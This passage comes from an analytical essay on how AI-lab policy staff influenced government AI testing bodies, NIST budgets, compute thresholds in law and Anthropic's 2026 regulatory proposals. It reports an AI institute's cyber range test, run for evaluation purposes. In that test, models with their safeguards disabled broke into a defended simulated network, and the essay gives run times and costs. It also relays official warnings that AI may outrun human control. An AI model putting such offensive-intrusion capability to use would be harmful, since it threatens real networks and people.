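| Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), United States | Up to $10 million a year from Congress | Developers agree to it |
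| AI Office, European Commission | More than 100 staff | The AI Act lets the Commission demand documents and test general-purpose models |

Britain's institute began in April 2023 as a taskforce with £100 million. The government turned it into the AI Safety Institute that November, when it hosted its AI summit at Bletchley Park, and renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025. It pays less than private companies, but Cavanaugh and Camilleri credit it with finding dozens of vulnerabilities by testing models before release. Institutes in other countries use its free testing software, Inspect.

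The Biden administration announced an American AI safety institute inside NIST in the same month as the Bletchley summit, and the Trump administration renamed it CAISI in June 2025. It has had trouble keeping a director. Chris Fall resigned in July 2026 after three months, and NIST's director took over as acting head (Bennet 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*).

The AI Office has the strongest formal powers. It can require a developer to give it access to a model, and under the AI Act's timetable the Commission could fine developers of general-purpose models from August 2026. A government with these powers doesn't need to act as the "standard customer" described in the 2021 paper.

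All three concentrate on the most powerful models. Whittlestone and Clark had also wanted governments to keep checking ordinary products, and their main example was uneven accuracy in facial recognition. When Britain renamed its institute, ministers said it would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. That part of the proposal has mostly been left to regulators and statistical agencies, which were already doing some of it. The US Census Bureau, for instance, has asked businesses about their use of AI every two weeks since September 2023, when about 4% said they used it to produce goods or services. The survey resembles one of the paper's eight pilots, but counting what businesses do is the bureau's normal work, and it would probably have done this without advice from an AI laboratory.

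### NIST's money and its framework

NIST's budget is a fair test of the policy staff's influence because they told Congress which agency to fund and, in 2023, how much to add. Anthropic asked in April 2023 for $15 million more for NIST's AI work. When Congress finished that budget in March 2024, it cut NIST's total by about a tenth but allowed the agency to spend up to $10 million on the new institute. Congress didn't guarantee extra funds for this, so the institute had to compete with NIST's older work for money.

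For the following year, President Biden requested roughly $50 million for NIST's AI duties, but Congress passed a stopgap law that kept most agencies' funding near existing levels. The 2026 budget again set aside up to $10 million for the institute, within about $55 million for all of NIST's AI work. The institute's allocation was no larger than two years earlier, though developers' spending had risen sharply.

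Hardly anyone in Congress spoke against the money for AI measurement, but an appropriator can support that work and still have dozens of more urgent requests. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Bill, 2027* covers $81 billion of spending, including weather satellites, the Justice Department and NASA. In its opening pages, the committee singles out the 2030 census as needing substantial extra money. Ten million dollars for AI measurement would be about one part in 8,000 of the total.

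NIST did better with its AI Risk Management Framework, published in January 2023. This voluntary guide for organisations that build or use AI divides risk management into four functions: govern (assign responsibility), map (work out where and how a system could do harm), measure (test for those harms) and manage (decide what to do about them). NIST leaves each organisation to decide how much risk is too much, so a company can carry out all four functions and still release a system that others would consider dangerous.

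The framework's origins are the best evidence that measurement advocacy before ChatGPT achieved something. Congress used the National AI Initiative Act, which became law at the start of 2021, to order NIST to write it. Much of the Act came from the House science committee, which had heard Clark's "weather forecasting" testimony in June 2019. But Clark was one of several witnesses, and President Trump had already told NIST in February 2019 to draw up a plan for AI standards, so Clark probably reinforced an idea that officials already had.

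The framework has since gained some legal force. Texas's 2025 AI law, for example, gives companies that follow NIST's guidance for generative AI a defence in court. Clark had hoped in 2018 that voluntary norms would become "templates for law", and this one did, though the law uses it to protect companies.

### What a state tester can find

The best demonstration of the new capacity came on 1 December 2026. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) described how two OpenAI models broke into the institute's hardest cyber range, a simulated company network for testing attackers. In April, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had been the first model to complete an earlier range, which imitated a small, weakly defended company and included a route in that the institute had planted. The institute spent five months building Zero Energy with the security firm SpecterOps, as a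 well-defended network with no planted route. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design.

OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on all 12 attempts. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs that finished, and the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's median successful run took 15.4 hours and cost $168 in computing, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. The fastest run took a little over five hours and cost about $50. The models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built or repaired their own tools, which the institute had not seen in its ranges before.

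The test has limits. OpenAI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, nobody was defending the network they attacked, and a set-up error gave them more initial access than the institute intended. The result shows what the models can do under these conditions, and a member of the public using the released product would probably get much less help. Still, it is the sort of finding Clark had wanted from a government, because it is specific, an official can understand it, and it comes from testers who do not sell the model. The institute tested GPT-6.2 Astra between 10 and 13 November, before its release.

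Ordinary customers could not have run this test, because they can't buy an unreleased model with its safeguards off. The institute therefore has much better access than Whittlestone and Clark asked for in 2021, when they ruled out relying on privileged access. It also depends more on privileged access than their proposal did. Cavanaugh and Camilleri note that the institute has no legal power to make a company share a model, and would need legislation to get that power.

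That weakness became obvious in September 2026. Britain had spent three years building the strongest testing team of any government, but it lost access to two leading developers' new models at the American government's request. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, relayed a Politico report that the White House had asked both companies to keep new models from the British testers until American agencies had examined them. The request applied to models they launched on 22 September, including Claude Opus 5.5. A senior American official defended it by saying "they're American companies". Cavanaugh and Camilleri say access returned after 17 days.

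In Britain the institute's warnings do reach the prime minister, so it is far from the disconnected measurement body that the 2021 paper warned about. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) reports that Prime Minister Andy Burnham quoted a letter from the institute to a parliamentary committee on 30 November. The institute was highly uncertain but believed that AI's capabilities could outrun people's ability to control them. It found "no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems.

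The policy response was mostly money and diplomacy. According to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), the Budget had added £500 million for testing frontier AI, cyber defences and the protection of schools, hospitals and councils, and Burnham would chair a new cabinet committee on AI. He asked AI companies to be transparent and offered them the institute's help with evaluation, but the binding duties in the announcement fall on others. A planned cyber security law would make essential services, including hospitals, report serious attacks within 24 hours and would cover data centres for the first time.

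Burnham may also have been reacting to an attack the week before, which he believed AI had assisted and which had forced services at the work and pensions ministry offline. Because the graph and the attack came in the same month, it is hard to separate their effects, and the policy staff never explained how to do so in their theory of change.

### From a compute graph to a legal threshold

Training compute is the one quantity that can be traced from OpenAI's 2018 graph into law. In October 2023 President Biden signed an executive order that required developers to notify the government when they trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, and to share the results of their safety tests. The threshold was 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences. Biden used the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law on industrial supplies for national defence, so he didn't need Congress to pass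 a new law. Critics disputed that the Act gave him this authority. President Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office in January 2025.

The EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, sets a lower threshold, presuming that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses a "systemic risk". The developer of such a model must notify the Commission, evaluate the model, including with adversarial tests, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. California's SB 53, a transparency law from September 2025, uses a threshold of 10²⁶ operations.

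Neither the executive order nor the AI Act cites OpenAI's graph, and the order's threshold of 10²⁶ operations does not come from it. That threshold is about 1.16 million petaflop/s-days, the graph's unit. This is roughly 600 times AlphaGo Zero's total, or a little over nine doublings. If compute had kept doubling every 3.4 months after AlphaGo Zero appeared in October 2017, a developer would have reached the threshold by the middle of 2020. No known model had reached it when Biden signed the order more than three years later. The Commission explained its own threshold by saying it would cover GPT-4 and probably Google's Gemini, the most advanced models of late 2023. OpenAI had not published GPT-4's compute, so outsiders such as Epoch AI had to estimate it.

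The choice of compute as the quantity to measure has a better-documented link to the laboratories. Ben Buchanan, who later became the White House's special adviser on AI and worked on the order, wrote *The AI Triad* (2020) for Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, where Clark was a fellow. It presents data, algorithms and computing power as the three ingredients of AI, and uses OpenAI's 300,000-fold figure to show how fast computing power had grown. In July 2023 Markus Anderljung of the Centre for the Governance of AI published *Frontier AI Regulation* with more than twenty co-authors, including Brundage, Hadfield and Whittlestone. It suggested 10²⁶ operations as an example of a simple threshold above which a model might have dangerous capabilities. Biden's order used the same figure less than four months later.

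This is good evidence that people connected with the policy staff helped bring compute into the discussions that led to the order. It doesn't prove that officials took the figure from the paper, since 10²⁶ was also the obvious round number just above the largest models of the day. Compute was also a practical choice because training is the stage a government can most easily see. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, points out that training a leading model may take 10,000 to 100,000 specialised chips, while a single cluster of a few chips can run it afterwards.

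The measure's weakness carried over into law. As algorithms improve, a compute threshold gets easier to stay under each year unless somebody keeps lowering it. Barnett, who works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and wants governments to keep the option of restraining AI development, cites estimates that better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given ability by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. Even at the slowest rate, a model that needed 10²⁶ operations in October 2023 could be matched three years later with about 4 × 10²⁴, which is below the European threshold as well. Hernandez's own work on efficiency had shown the same effect by 2020.

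### ChatGPT, the summits and the policy staff

The dates point to ChatGPT as the immediate cause. Graphs of AI progress had not prompted comparable action in the four and a half years between Clark's first testimony in April 2018 and ChatGPT's release in November 2022, when NIST gained a dozen AI posts and its funding then went flat. In the twelve months after the release, Britain created its taskforce and institute, and the United States announced its own institute and adopted compulsory reporting. According to Clark, the number of officials contacting Anthropic also jumped in that period.

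The policy staff did much of their work in Washington, but Britain spent several times as much on its institute as the United States, which budgeted up to $10 million. This also counts against their work being the cause. Cavanaugh and Camilleri say that Britain often helped other countries, including France and Japan, set up their institutes. Governments seem to have copied each other after the summits more than they responded to visits from OpenAI or Anthropic.

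ChatGPT's release does not explain why governments responded with testing bodies, though. They could have created licensing agencies, as Altman proposed to the Senate, or done nothing. The political scientist John Kingdon argued in *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984) that a crisis or change of mood opens a brief "window" for action, and that officials then turn to solutions that people have already been proposing. On this account, the policy staff's years of briefing mattered because it meant a proposal was ready when the window opened.

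Some evidence is consistent with this work having influenced governments. Matt Clifford, who had commented on a draft of the 2021 paper, became one of the prime minister's two representatives for the Bletchley summit. Jade Leung, who had led work on governance at OpenAI, became the British institute's chief technology officer. Paul Christiano, another former OpenAI researcher, became head of AI safety at the American one. In July 2023 Clark addressed the UN Security Council, which Britain was chairing, and urged governments to develop their own ability to test AI systems. These links between people show that the idea had a path into government, but not that it caused governments to build what they did.

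Other people and groups could also have influenced governments. Ian Hogarth, the investor who chaired the British taskforce, had co-written an annual *State of AI Report* since 2018, so he had been publicising measurements of AI progress for as long as Clark had. The group now called METR had tested GPT-4 before its release, which gave officials a working example of a pre-release test. Open letters on AI risk made the subject front-page news in the spring of 2023, and that May Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, met the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The following month he announced that all three companies would give Britain early access to their models. The companies' chief executives made that decision, though their policy staff may have advised them.

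Clark estimated that he had gained "a decent amount of influence" by 2022, but no official has publicly credited his graphs with a budget or a statute. The evidence supports the smaller claim that the policy staff and their collaborators made some responses easier for governments to choose. Without them, Britain would probably still have built a testing institute in 2023, since it had a willing prime minister, money and plenty of other advisers. The compute thresholds are the part of the record most likely to have been different.

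### How the 2021 predictions turned out

Whittlestone and Clark predicted what would happen if governments did not adopt their proposal. Governments did adopt part of it, though late, so even an accurate prediction does not clearly confirm the theory behind the prediction.

They expected companies to exploit the lack of monitoring and release AI that harmed third parties. This kind of harm did occur in the weeks around New Year 2026, when users of Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's xAI, had it alter photographs of real women, and some children, to show them undressed. The images appeared publicly on X. British regulators noticed without a monitoring team and opened an investigation within weeks under an existing online safety law. At least in this case, the harm happened because the company had no duty to prevent it before launch, rather than because governments lacked monitoring.

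Their second forecast was that governments caught by surprise would pass hurried and imprecise laws. It has been more accurate for orders than for statutes. China published draft rules for generative AI within five months of ChatGPT's release. EU negotiators added the compute threshold to the AI Act in the final stage of talks, though the Act had been under discussion since 2021. But Congress passed no general AI law, and California passed its law almost three years after ChatGPT, following the veto of an earlier bill.

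The clearest case of haste was the June 2026 order that cut off foreign users of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 three days after Anthropic released the models. DW reports that the order covered foreign nationals everywhere, including Anthropic employees, so the company shut off every customer to be sure of complying. Insurance Journal's *Anthropic Block Marks US Reversal, Warning to Silicon Valley* (2026) calls the move unprecedented. Anthropic says it submits its models to CAISI before release. If it did so this time, voluntary testing did not prevent the sudden order. According to Semafor's *US limits use of Anthropic AI models Fable 5 and Mythos*, an executive order had also recently told agencies to create a voluntary scheme in which developers could give the government up to 30 days' early access to powerful models.

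Governments with good testers get surprised too. After the Zero Energy result, the head of the British institute wrote, "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer." Through measurement he learned of the result before anyone else in government, which is valuable, but he had not been able to predict it.

Whittlestone and Clark's most useful prediction was that private interests would pay for measurement and shape it. FrontierMath, a test of advanced mathematics, is an example. Epoch AI built it with money from OpenAI, which had access to most of the problems and solutions. Epoch did not disclose this arrangement until December 2024, when OpenAI was already advertising its score. Nothing suggests that OpenAI cheated, but other developers and some of the mathematicians who wrote the problems had not known about the arrangement. By contrast, the British institute is public, and METR relies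 on donations and does not take payment from developers for its evaluations. Private companies control evaluators' access more than they control the field itself. Hadfield writes in *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate* (Washington Examiner, 2026) that METR and similar groups depend on whatever access they can negotiate.

In its own legislative framework that June, Anthropic had proposed that such reports should let someone with only the public information reach a similar conclusion about the level of risk as someone who has seen everything. Anthropic roughly met this standard on its overall conclusion but not on monitoring. Nobody outside would have known about the monitoring shortfall if the company had not chosen to give METR access, which neither METR nor a government tester in Britain or the United States could have required.

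### What Anthropic asks for now

By 2026 Anthropic was asking for legal duties on AI developers that its staff had left out of all their early requests to Congress. In July 2024 it asked California's legislature to narrow SB 1047, a safety bill, so that the state could generally penalise a developer only after harm had occurred. It later wrote that the amended bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, while OpenAI opposed the bill. In September 2025 Anthropic endorsed SB 53, which requires large developers to publish their safety framework, report serious incidents and protect whistleblowers. On its policy page it also lists New York's RAISE Act and Illinois' SB 315 among the laws it has supported, and adds that transparency alone is not enough for the most serious risks.

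In its June 2026 framework, Anthropic writes that there should "ultimately" be a way to block or deter dangerous releases, and offers "a range of options". This is more tentative than press accounts, which suggested that Anthropic wanted government to be able to block models that fail tests. The framework would apply to companies that train models with more than 10²⁵ operations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. Every option includes fines for skipping required tests. Under the stronger options, an agency could also stop a developer from releasing further models, or restrict models already on the market in extreme cases.

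One safeguard Anthropic suggests against overreach would bar the agency from acting on its own assessment of a model's risk. The agency could act only on listed failures, such as a missing report, an unqualified evaluator, or a finding of significant risk by the developer or the independent evaluator. If Congress adopted this option and CAISI independently found something like the Zero Energy result, that finding alone would not be grounds for a block. Anthropic's worry about overreach is reasonable, since its products had just been taken offline on evidence it considered thin. Reason's *The White House vs. Anthropic's New AI Model* (2026) quotes the company as supporting a power to block unsafe releases through a process "grounded in technical facts". But the option fits poorly with the company's five years of arguing that governments should be able to judge for themselves. Anthropic partly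 answers this by hoping that a government agency could eventually do the independent evaluator's job.

Anthropic's request for binding rules looks more like a change of course than the completion of a plan that began with measurement. Its defenders can point out that Hadfield and Clark were proposing compulsory oversight by 2020, and that Anthropic called measurement a prerequisite for regulation in 2023. But the first stage of a plan normally ends when it has produced what the next stage needs, and Anthropic says in the framework that independent evaluation is still immature. It asked for binding rules because the models had become more dangerous, not because the measurement work was finished. The change is to Anthropic's credit, since stricter rules would cost it money, although its larger rivals would bear them too and its smaller ones would be exempt.

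Congress has not yet decided on either stage. In June 2026 the House science committee advanced a bill from Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, that would establish CAISI in law and authorise its funding, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). This would make CAISI harder for a future president to abolish, but Congress would still have to provide the money separately. The same committee approved a similar Obernolte bill in September 2024, which expired when that Congress ended. In 2025 Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal proposed a much stricter measure that would require developers to put advanced models through an Energy Department evaluation programme before releasing them. It has not passed.

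The proposal closest to the policy staff's ideas is the Great American AI Act, from Obernolte and the Massachusetts Democrat Lori Trahan. Hadfield, who supports it, explains that developers of the most powerful models would have to submit to licensed private verifiers. CAISI, working with the White House science office, security agencies and outside experts, would decide how much risk was acceptable. The verifiers would report to CAISI at least twice a year, and if one found a model too dangerous to release, a state or federal attorney general could ask a court to block its release.

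The bill's design closely resembles the regulatory market that Hadfield and Clark described in 2020. Hadfield credits it to her work with colleagues at Fathom, an organisation that promotes independent verification of AI, and does not mention Clark. Even so, the bill can be traced to the policy staff's writing more clearly than any budget for measurement can, though that writing is an academic paper they never put to Congress. Hadfield favours licensing verifiers over simply giving CAISI more money because adequate tests do not exist yet and she expects a private market to invent them faster. CAISI would still have to judge whether the verifiers were any good, on a budget that Congress has so far kept at about $10 million a year.
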